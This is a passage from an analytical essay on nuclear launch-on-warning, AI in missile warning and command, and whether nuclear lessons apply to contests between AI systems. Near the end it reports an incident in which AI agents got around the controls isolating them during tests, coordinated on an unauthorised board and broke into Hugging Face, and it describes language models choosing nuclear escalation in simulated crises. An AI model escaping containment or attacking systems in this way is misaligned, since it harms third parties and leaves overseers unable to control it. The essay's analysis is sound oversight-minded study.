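### Ordering a delayed strike

Some proposals try to keep the threat of retaliation while removing the pressure to launch quickly. Ford would have left the missiles on alert but reduced the president's reasons for using them early. He recommended missile defences and a command system that could survive an attack. He wrote that together these would make riding out an attack a credible choice, "arguably for the first time in decades".

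Ford's remark is a large concession to the critics, because it suggests that official assurances about waiting had not been fully credible. Strengthening the command system has no obvious strategic drawback, but missile defences might make Russia or China readier to launch early, for fear that the few weapons it had left after an American strike would not get through.

Falcone and colleagues favoured "decide under attack", an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD. When a warning came, the president could order some or all of the nuclear forces to strike after a delay. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. If an attack killed the president or cut communications, the strike would go ahead.

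A delayed order would reassure a president who feared that nobody would be left to retaliate, but safety would then depend on a cancellation getting through. Falcone and colleagues recognised that a hacker might fake an attack on several systems, provoke the delayed order and then cut communications. They thought that the delay and the many ways of reaching the forces would prevent a mistaken launch. A safer version would also require the forces to confirm a nuclear explosion before they fired, much as the Atlantic commander had to under Eisenhower's instructions. That version would not save the silo missiles, so it makes sense only if the surviving weapons are enough.

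### Where the two sides part

The disagreement can be written as a comparison of two kinds of war. Let *A* be the yearly chance of a massive attack if the United States gives up the option, and *r* the share of such attacks that the option would deter. Let *F* be the number of serious false alarms a year, and *m* the chance that one of them leads to a mistaken launch. If the two wars would be equally bad, the option prevents more wars than it causes when:

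*A* × *r* > *F* × *m*

The earlier illustrative figures were one false alarm every 2 years and one attack every 1,000 years. At those rates, if one false alarm in 100,000 led to a launch, the option would have to deter only 0.5 percent of attacks to be worth keeping. If one in 1,000 did, it would have to deter half of them.

Defenders of the option think *m* is tiny because officers have caught every false alarm so far. Lowther and Williams compared the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes never line up all the way through. The record is consistent with a low figure, but the earlier arithmetic showed that it is too short to distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

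Critics think *r* is tiny. There is even less evidence about this, since nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. But uncertainty about the silos probably wouldn't stop a leader who was willing to risk retaliation from hundreds of submarine warheads. The option would matter most to a leader who believed that the submarines were vulnerable or that Washington would lose contact with them.

How much ICBMs add to deterrence is a separate question from whether to launch them before impact. Chambers and colleagues defended ICBMs partly because an attacker has to strike hundreds of separate targets spread over several thousand square miles. Without the silos, a small set of targets would include every American strategic weapon except those on submarines at sea. But an attacker has to aim at 400 missiles whether the United States would launch them before impact or after it, so this is a much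 better argument for keeping ICBMs than for keeping the option to launch them early.

The disagreement about command is the hardest to settle with public evidence. If no one could reach the submarines after an attack, a president would have a strong reason to launch everything before the incoming missiles hit. But the attacks most likely to destroy the command system, such as missiles fired at Washington from a nearby submarine, might also leave no time to launch on warning. More survivable communications and well-prepared successors would help in both cases.

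The two sides agree on more than their articles suggest. Lowther and Williams agreed with Montoya and Kemp that it would be "far sounder" to build forces that could survive a first strike, and they recommended mobile missiles, more hardened facilities and dispersed bombers. If the command system can survive, keeping the missiles on alert but waiting for impact before launching would remove most of the danger from false alarms and avoid the race to re-alert. The president could still panic and launch earlier, but no one would ask for a decision before the warheads landed.

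### American policy in late 2026

The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review kept the option but said the United States "does not rely" on it, because American forces could withstand an initial attack. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2024 that prompt launch options might no longer dominate American war plans, because successive reviews had added smaller and slower options.

The Trump administration is revising the guidance for using nuclear weapons. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants more emphasis on shorter-range weapons for a regional war with Russia or China. He doubts that adversaries believe the American threat to destroy their nuclear forces with long-range missiles, according to The Insider's *NBC*, a Russian-language summary of NBC News reporting from August 2026. An official said the new strategy would remove none of the president's options, but some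 members of Congress feared that forces would become less prepared to carry out the larger options. The government had not yet formally adopted the strategy.

Colby described the work as an update to employment guidance, not a broad review like the one in 2022, according to Newsbomb's summary of *Washington Times* reporting. Stated policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons had not changed. At the end of September, Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published testimony in which Colby spoke of "increasing" the president's nuclear options.

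None of these accounts mentions a change to the option to launch before impact. The new guidance could still affect it indirectly. Planners want to launch ICBMs quickly partly to hit Russian missiles before they leave their silos. If the Pentagon put less weight on destroying Russian nuclear forces, it would have less reason to launch quickly.

The end of arms control could make the option harder to give up. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and the administration has hinted that it may deploy more of them, according to Digi24's *Mișcare strategică a Pentagonului*. Each Minuteman now carries one warhead, which makes it a less attractive target. Adding warheads would give Russia more reason to attack the silos, and a president would have more to lose by waiting for impact.

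Congress has shown more interest in who may start a nuclear war than in launching on warning. The bills the Congressional Research Service listed in 2024 mostly concerned first use of nuclear weapons. The main one, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, would not stop a launch on a false alarm, because it exempts a president who has determined that an enemy launched first. Several annual defence acts have protected the current posture by barring the Pentagon from spending money to lower the ICBMs' alert level or cut their number below 400.

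The government also plans to keep missiles in silos for decades. Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman, was originally expected to cost $77.7 billion and enter service in 2029. By January 2024 the estimate had risen to about $160 billion, largely because of the cost of building silos and launch centres (Military Times, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, 2026). That July the Pentagon decided to continue the programme, with a revised estimate of $140.9 billion, but withdrew its approval for full development and ordered a restructuring.

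U.S. Air Force officials said they expected a new approval decision on the Sentinel missile by the end of 2026 and the first operational missiles in the early 2030s (U.S. Air Force, *Delivering deterrence*, 2026). General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told senators that a new cost estimate would be ready by summer (Defense Daily, *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*), but it was still not ready in September (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). That month the programme finished stacking an inert missile for the first time, with flight tests due to begin in 2027 (Stassis, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, 2026).

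The delay means keeping Minuteman longer. *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that GAO has warned about the risks of doing so. Replacing the old system involves more than 600 facilities in five states. Sentinel will be fixed in place, like Minuteman, so a president in the 2030s who wants to launch it before impact will face the same deadline.

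## Does AI in warning and command give people more time or less?

AI could give a president only a few more minutes by sorting sensor data faster, because missile flight times and radar range largely determine how much time there is. It could help more by stopping false alarms before they reach anyone senior. But it could also make a false alarm harder to question, if officers see one confident summary instead of several separate readings. As of late 2026 there was no public evidence that any nuclear-armed state had let AI decide on a launch, though AI was already shaping military intelligence that could reach the people who do decide.

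### How many minutes could software save?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* gives the usual argument in favour. AI could process large volumes of satellite, radar and other data, and so leave decision-makers more time. Blair's timeline gives a rough ceiling on how much. His warning teams take three minutes to assess what the satellites have detected. If software did all of that work instantly, the president's briefing would end at H+7 instead of H+10:

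27 − 7 − 10 = 10 minutes

That is three minutes more than Blair's seven, but all three come at the start of the window. The ground radars still can't detect the missiles until between H+10 and H+15, however fast a computer reads the satellite data. A president who waited for the slowest radar report would have two minutes left, as before. The president could use the extra time to get advisers on the line, but not to weigh the evidence that matters most. For a submarine missile that lands after fifteen minutes, the same saving would still leave no time to decide, because the window would only go from minus five minutes to minus two.

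The saved time might also go into a faster reply. In principle, a president who has decided to launch gains little by giving the order at H+12 instead of H+17, unless an attack on Washington might cut communications first. But armed forces often want AI for its speed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, telling senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Accelerating a decision could mean reaching the same choice sooner or having more time to think about it, and the difference matters greatly to a president facing a possible false alarm.

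Outside the nuclear field, faster analysis can lead to faster strikes, as in the 2026 war with Iran. American forces used AI to sort through potential targets and struck more than 10,000 in the first four weeks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). That is an average of about one every four minutes. The commentary says nuclear planners probably do not feel the same pressure, because their targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. This is a good point about targeting, but it is weaker for warning, where officers have only minutes to work out what a sensor has detected.

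### Would AI have caught the old false alarms?

Better filtering could matter more than speed. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses machine learning (it learns patterns from examples) to judge whether an object is likely to be a missile, based on its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

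The false alarms described earlier allow a rough test of these ideas, and the Soviet alarm of 1983 is the best case for them. Patches of sunlit cloud do not move like rockets, and a program trained on enough examples of both might have told them apart. But the satellite system had been in service for less than a year, and the sun, clouds and satellite rarely lined up in that way, so there would have been few examples to train it on.

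AI could have helped most with errors in sensing, but several of the best-known false alarms had other causes. In November 1979, a program checking speeds and altitudes would probably have accepted the test scenario as a real attack, because the scenario was realistic. Better analysis of sensor data would have changed nothing in June 1980, when the faulty chip corrupted messages leaving NORAD, or in 1995, when the only thing the Russian radar crew lacked was Norway's notice of the rocket launch.

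Filtering can also screen out warnings of real attacks. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI may bring both false positives (alarms without an attack) and false negatives (attacks that raise no alarm). For any given program, a stricter setting produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

How strictly a state should filter warnings depends on what it plans to do with them. If it can ride out an attack, missing a warning means losing the option to launch early and some time to prepare. If it depends on launching before impact, it could lose most of its force by missing a warning, so it would want doubtful tracks to get through. The states with the most to fear from a false alarm would then have the strongest reason to tolerate more of them. This pattern fits the Chinese technical writings that Richter and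 Tom cited, where the main worry was missing a real attack.

Developers also have no recorded data on a massive nuclear attack, the event they most need a program to recognise. Missile tests and space launches provide plenty of data, but only on single rockets. A program would have to learn what such an attack looks like from simulations much like the scenario that appeared on NORAD's screens.

### One score from many sensors

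In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts". It should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Some results would go to analysts and some directly to other machines. The software was still a planned purchase, with proposals due on 24 September.

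The article is about missile defence and does not mention nuclear warning, though Agahi thought the plan was relevant to it. A few seconds can matter to an operator deciding which incoming missile to shoot at, but they would hardly matter to a president, since the conference call alone takes five minutes to assemble.

The confidence score could matter a great deal. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* reports that the software should give high-confidence notifications about objects flying close together, even when the data is degraded. The software might justify that confidence by filling gaps in one source with data from another. But a warning officer most needs to know about uncertainty when the data is poor, and a single confidence score would not show where the gaps were.

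An accurate score can also mislead. A 99 percent match with known missiles measures how closely an object resembles a missile, not the chance that an attack is under way, which also depends on how rare attacks are. People can confuse the two, as trained doctors did with test results. American warning teams already reduce doubt to a label when they report no, medium or high confidence, but unlike with a score, a commander can ask the team why it chose that label.

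The greater danger is that software could link sensors that used to be independent. If one program interprets both the satellite and the radar data, an error in it could make both appear to confirm an attack, and the second sensor would then add no evidence. In 1979 and 1980 officers could check NORAD's data against direct satellite feeds, and that check worked. A combined display would give officers one more thing to compare if it were added beside such feeds, but they would lose this check if it replaced them.

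### What was in use by late 2026

Scharre and Depp, who wrote about AI in the nuclear chain of command in 2024, told an interviewer in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp gave one example of continuing nuclear work, the use of AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from hackers. NC3 is the people and equipment that link warning sensors, leaders and weapons.

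| Use | Status | Likely effect on the decision window |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated detection and tracking of missiles | In use | Already part of Blair's first few minutes |
| AI to protect NC3 from hackers | Under way | None directly, but might prevent a faked warning |
| Machine learning to reject false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Fewer false alarms to assess |
| Combined, confidence-scored threat alerts | Proposals due in September 2026 | Seconds |
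| Automated launch | Advocated by a few writers | Would remove the decision |

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's plans and the cybersecurity work, unless he meant "directly" narrowly. The boundary of NC3 is also unclear. Shanahan noted that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and a very large number of other networks and sensors feed into them or could. Whether Northrop Grumman's missile-tracking software counts as AI in nuclear command depends on where that boundary is set.

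Most writing on the subject expresses worry. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a chatbot search that found several hundred works since 2022 with a mainly negative view. The article argues that the worries have some basis but cover only a small part of what analysts should discuss. It is right that the details matter, because "AI in nuclear command" can mean a virus scanner or a machine that fires missiles, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

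### AI outside the nuclear system

Shanahan was less worried about the official warning system than about everything around it. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a September speech in Washington, he said the most consequential risks might come from AI speeding up decisions and shaping what commanders believe to be true, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

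In a 2025 article, Shanahan described how an AI error could influence advice to the president. An image-recognition program might misidentify a vehicle in a satellite photograph. An analyst might then use a language model to summarise several reports, one of which contains the mistake, and a planner might rely on the summary. By the time an adviser speaks to the president, nobody on the call may know that AI was involved. Shanahan warned that in a real crisis there might be no time to ask. He wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

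The boarding operation described earlier, which American forces nearly carried out on intelligence that a language model had invented, closely resembles his example and supports his view that the problem can start far from any nuclear system. An enemy could also cause such errors deliberately. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists data poisoning, or corrupting the data an AI system relies on, and Shanahan mentioned faked recordings of political and military leaders.

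This kind of error would do most of its damage before any alarm. A false report that an enemy was preparing to attack would make a later false alarm more believable, as a real crisis does. Disclosure would help at that stage because analysts would have hours or days to go back to the original reports, but it would be much less useful to a president with seven minutes left.

AI in an enemy's hands could also make leaders feel less able to wait before launching, even though they would have just as much time to decide. Shanahan thought that if AI could reliably find mobile launchers and submarines, states would lose confidence that they could retaliate after an attack and might be more tempted to strike first. A state in that position would also have more reason to launch on warning.

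Hypersonic gliders, which AI Frontiers says use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, would mainly leave a president with less information rather than less time. AI Frontiers claims that they cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to under ten, but 15 to 30 minutes is roughly a missile's whole flight time, and in Blair's account the president already gets under ten minutes of it.

### Proposals to automate the launch

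Adam Lowther, who defended the option to launch before impact, and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own "dead hand". Schwartz and Horowitz described its purpose as deterring a nuclear attack on Washington. The argument is clearest for missiles from a nearby submarine, which could leave the president no time to decide. An enemy might then hope to prevent retaliation by killing the country's leaders before they could order it, and a system that responded without their order would remove that hope.

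Much depends on what would trigger the response. Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion and, in most accounts, then left the decision to a person. A system that waited for an explosion would not help save the silo missiles, and American submarines can already retaliate late if someone with authority survives to order it. Delegating that authority to a person in advance could cover much of the remaining gap. A system that fired on sensor data alone could save those missiles, but it would remove the people who recognised every false alarm described earlier. It would solve a real problem, but its risk would be much larger than Perimeter's.

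Schwartz and Horowitz were more concerned that a government might automate its weapons to win a confrontation it had started. They tested the idea in survey experiments on British members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future in which Russia invaded Estonia and warned NATO countries not to help. Each respondent read a randomly assigned version of the warning, which was either a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. They then rated how likely nuclear use was if NATO helped Estonia anyway, and how willing they were to give in.

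Explicit nuclear threats were more believable and more effective than vague ones. The evidence that automation added anything was weaker. Schwartz and Horowitz found some sign of an advantage from automation in all three samples, but called the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and limited their claim to certain circumstances. In their 2026 article for a general audience, they omit this caution and say that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down.

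Automating the threat also had drawbacks for the country making it. It made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than the vague threat did. Members of the public thought an automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use than one controlled by humans, but members of parliament did not. This difference is concerning because politicians would have to respond to the threat.

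The experiment probably makes such threats look easier than they would be. Respondents learned from the survey that the system was automated, but a real government would have to convince its enemy that it had switched the system on and would not quietly switch it off. It would also have to accept the same danger of an accident as its enemy. The study is better evidence that leaders might be tempted to automate than that doing so would work for them.

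AI Frontiers argues that politicians would not be tempted at all to let AI make nuclear decisions. Its reasons are that politicians do not hand over the most important decision of their lives, voters would punish anyone who tried, and AI systems remain too easy for an enemy to fool. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by China's military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

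The last point is weak evidence, because a military would be unlikely to advertise such a project. History also counts against the first point, since Eisenhower's advance permission and Perimeter both delegated the decision in case the leaders were dead or out of contact. But Eisenhower delegated it to people, and Perimeter probably did too, so the record is also consistent with a reluctance to trust a machine with the final step.

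### Language models in simulated crises

Language models might advise leaders long before anyone lets one launch a missile. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behaved when playing the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a score, such as 0 for a return to the starting position, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options but not their scores.

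At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

Payne compared games with and without a deadline. Nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a shorter limit written into the story. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

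| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The other two models were about as aggressive either way, and Claude did worse with a deadline mainly because GPT-5.2 had started to fight back. The results therefore don't show that deadlines make language models in general more aggressive.

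Even that is uncertain, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, about the survival of a regime or the fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledged that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. He mentioned that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike story, when nobody enforced a deadline. This is closer to a fair comparison, but it covers one model in a few games.

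The deadline in Payne's games also differs from a president's. It was a final turn, after which the side that was behind would lose, and the models did not have to think any faster as it approached. GPT-5.2 reasoned on the last turn of one game that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". This resembles the pressure to use missiles before losing them, but has little to do with judging a warning in minutes.

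The first-strike games were closer to that problem, because each leader was told that intelligence suggested an imminent nuclear attack. In one, Claude pointed out that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could start the war Claude was trying to prevent. It opened with the mildest action any model chose in the tournament. In another, Gemini concluded that it was losing its chance to strike first and launched everything on the fourth turn. These games show that the choice of model could matter as much as the intelligence, though two games are too few to show which response is typical.

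Critics objected to the game's rules and to how newspapers reported it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that aggression helped players win and that the accident rule forced escalation. Both points are fair. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model that made concessions would have been playing badly. The post also claims that the models did not use nuclear weapons on cities in more than 95 percent of games. That is true only if the two accidents are excluded, since one deliberate case in 21 games is just under 5 percent.

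A commentary in War on the Rocks praised the design and thought Payne was more careful than most of the headlines. AI Frontiers objected that such studies assume a leader who has handed the decision to a machine or would follow its advice blindly. That objection applies more to the headlines than to Payne's paper, since he had written that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His concern was AI that helps select targets or assess escalation. He also expected newer models to replace these three soon and perhaps behave differently. For an adviser, the most useful warning in his results is that a model that seems restrained in one kind of test may not be in another.

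### What the pledges of human control cover

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", as CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* summarised their non-binding joint statement. AI Frontiers described the agreement as easy because neither leader would have considered anything else, while Scharre and Depp called China's public agreement a valuable first step. Both may be right, since an easy promise today can still make it more awkward for a later government to do the opposite.

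In a 2022 United Nations working paper, the United States, Britain and France had already gone further, promising to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" seems to include the warning, although the paper does not mention AI. Shanahan found the same language in an early draft of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

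| Commitment | Decision to launch | Warning behind the decision |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Human control | Human control of "critical" actions |
| Political Declaration on military AI, final text | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Human control | Not mentioned |

None of these promises binds Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel to human control of nuclear decisions. In the United States, Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers. But SIPRI found that states do not agree on what "human in the loop" or "human control" means.

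In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of slides for a Pugwash conference, Lin (2025) raised the possibility that the president "is being informed only by screens driven by GPT". He noted that "in the loop" clearly covers the decision to launch, but asked whether it also covers the assessment of early warning and recommendations about targets. Under the 2024 wording, a president could order a launch because of a software summary that nobody had checked, without either government breaking its promise.

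An article in War on the Rocks similarly argued that preventing AI from taking control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for agreements that turn the broad principle into practical safeguards. For warning, one such safeguard would be to have different people read the satellite and radar data and report separately, without first seeing a combined score. This might use up some of the minutes that faster software had saved, but it would give the president a separate human reading to compare with the software's answer. Another safeguard would be to tell the president which parts of the briefing came from AI, which would take a few seconds.

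## Do the nuclear lessons hold for contests between AI systems?

The nuclear lessons hold for contests between AI systems mainly when the action is rare and easy to recognise, such as a cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command. They hold poorly for the thousands of smaller moves, because people can't judge those one at a time. Software can also act without the delay of a missile's flight, so people may have no time to decide unless someone reserves it beforehand.

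### What a meaningful decision needs

A meaningful human decision is one in which a person has time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse, and in which refusing makes a difference. The nuclear cases suggest five conditions for it:

1. Someone reserves the time in advance. An American president gets only the minutes left over from detection, briefing and launch, whereas the late Soviet procedure made everyone wait for explosions.
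2. The evidence comes from a source that the same fault could not have affected. In 1979 and 1980 officers dismissed the alarms mainly because the sensors had detected nothing.
3. The person can refuse, and the refusal takes effect. A Minuteman crew can refuse to turn its keys, but other crews can still launch the missiles.
4. If nobody acts, nothing irreversible happens. Petrov's superiors did not have to cancel a launch, because there would be none unless they ordered it.
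5. The country can absorb a blow and answer later, as Britain can with a submarine at sea.

The last condition probably matters most, because a leader who can respond later has time to wait for evidence. But these conditions come only from alarms that ended without a war.

### Software has no flight time

Machine tempo is a pace at which automated systems act faster than people can assess each move. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control. Some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar".

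A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and better computers will do little to shorten that. Planners could therefore work out decades ago roughly how long a president would have to decide. Two automated cyber systems might exchange moves in milliseconds, or one might go undetected in the other's network for months, so nobody can calculate the decision window in advance.

Events in American financial markets moved at close to machine speed on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash. The two federal market regulators reconstructed it in a joint report that September. Prices were already falling when, at 2.32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms then began passing the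 contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

In fourteen seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, those firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their own holdings. One second later the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

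The pause was automatic, so it didn't depend on anyone understanding the crash in five seconds, which nobody could have done. People had made the meaningful decision earlier, when they wrote the rule and chose what would trigger it. The pause interrupted the selling and gave buyers a chance to return. The timing suggests that it helped, though we can't tell from one crash what would have happened without it.

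The pause could work because the contract traded on a single exchange, which could halt all trading in it at once. Shares traded on many exchanges, and no common pause took effect that afternoon. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, but a missile launch cannot be reversed. In June regulators approved a pause in trading individual shares that applied on every exchange.

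An exchange can halt trading for everyone in a market, but no authority can pause both American and Chinese AI systems. Each government can pause only its own. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), suggested that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A government could install one without other states' agreement because it would restrain only that government's systems. Choosing the trigger would be harder than in a market, where an exchange can use prices, because no comparable number measures how close a crisis is to nuclear war.

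### Thousands of small choices

A nuclear launch is a single choice that most presidents never have to consider. A cyber contest between AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, consists of many small steps such as scanning a network, blocking an address or trying a password. Each may look harmless. Suppose agents take 1,000 such steps and each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing something the other side would treat as an attack. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one step does so is:

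1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A person asked to approve all 1,000 steps would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. It makes more sense to decide beforehand which kinds of step the agents may take alone. Like a British prime minister writing a letter to a submarine commander, the person deciding has plenty of time but doesn't yet know the situation.

The US Army is already sorting tasks in this way. Its cyber command began building AI agents for a few roles in April 2026 and later planned a whole team of them, for attack as well as defence. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop". He also said that each machine team checks in with its human team daily. Having a human in the loop and checking in daily are different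 levels of control, because an agent can take many steps between checks. Eubank may have meant that people do both, but "in the loop" doesn't establish how much of the agents' work they approve.

Refusal can be more effective here than in a missile silo, since an operator who switches off an agent may stop it, but the operator still has to notice that something is wrong. Kimball warned that an algorithm might give commanders under pressure a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. Weiner's survey had already shown that a much simpler list can have this effect.

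### Who attacked, and did anyone mean to?

In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

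METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents in its August report on the incident, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. At ten seconds each, one person would need this long to look through them:

70,000 × 10 = 700,000 seconds ≈ 194 hours

Twenty people could have done it in about ten hours each, so the volume alone did not make oversight impossible. The attack also lasted for days, far longer than the seven minutes a president has. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and its partner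 Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they could say little about the earlier weeks.

The incident therefore illustrates how hard it can be to identify an attacker, but it is a poor example of machines moving too fast for people. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noted that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for its credentials to be disabled and found that they already had been. The victim's records supplied the independent evidence. But this was an accident during a company's tests, and neither side was a government preparing to retaliate.

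A missile launch is simpler to identify than a computer intrusion, because rockets obey known physics and a launch from a silo field shows whose missile it is. Two security logs can look like independent evidence when one intruder has altered both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warned in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

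Even a reliable log may not show whether anyone ordered the attack. Suppose investigators start out thinking that a deliberate attack and a runaway agent are equally likely, and then trace the attack to a rival's military agent. If 90 percent of both kinds of attack would leave that trace, the odds do not change:

(1 ÷ 1) × (0.90 ÷ 0.90) = 1

The investigators now know where the attack came from, but it is still equally likely to have been deliberate or accidental. A missile can also launch by accident, as the crew in the 1984 Minuteman incident briefly had reason to fear. But hundreds of missiles are very unlikely to launch by accident at the same time, whereas hundreds of copies of one AI model could all make the same mistake.

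Inspecting the agent might not settle the matter either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) described how inspectors under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutrons its warheads emitted. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for what an AI system will do. Fujimoto and Benz judged the methods for examining a model's inner workings too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

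They also correctly pointed out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Their contrast between nuclear infrastructure and small AI laboratories is less convincing, since companies train the most capable models in enormous data centres that a satellite can photograph. But a finished model is a file that someone can copy, so counting data centres would not reveal how many agents a country has or what they are doing.

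### When waiting has a price

Inaction is a worse default for cyber defence than for nuclear retaliation, because a network operator who waits during a real intrusion may lose more files every minute, while a leader who waits out a false missile alarm loses nothing.

A country could set different defaults for its own networks and for foreign ones. Its software could block traffic, disconnect machines and restore backups at home without human approval, since the country would suffer most of the harm from a mistake and could usually reverse it. The software would need a human order to enter or damage a foreign network. A rival may still mistake an automatic defensive response for an attack.

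The ability to absorb an attack probably transfers better than any other condition. Most cyberattacks do damage that people can repair, and spare systems and offline backups make it easier to wait. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University (2026) recommended parallel systems, so that one failure could not bring down the whole, along with kill switches and better testing. But backups can't recover a stolen secret. They may also do little to reassure a leader who thinks an intruder is inside the nuclear command system, which the country would need to retaliate later.

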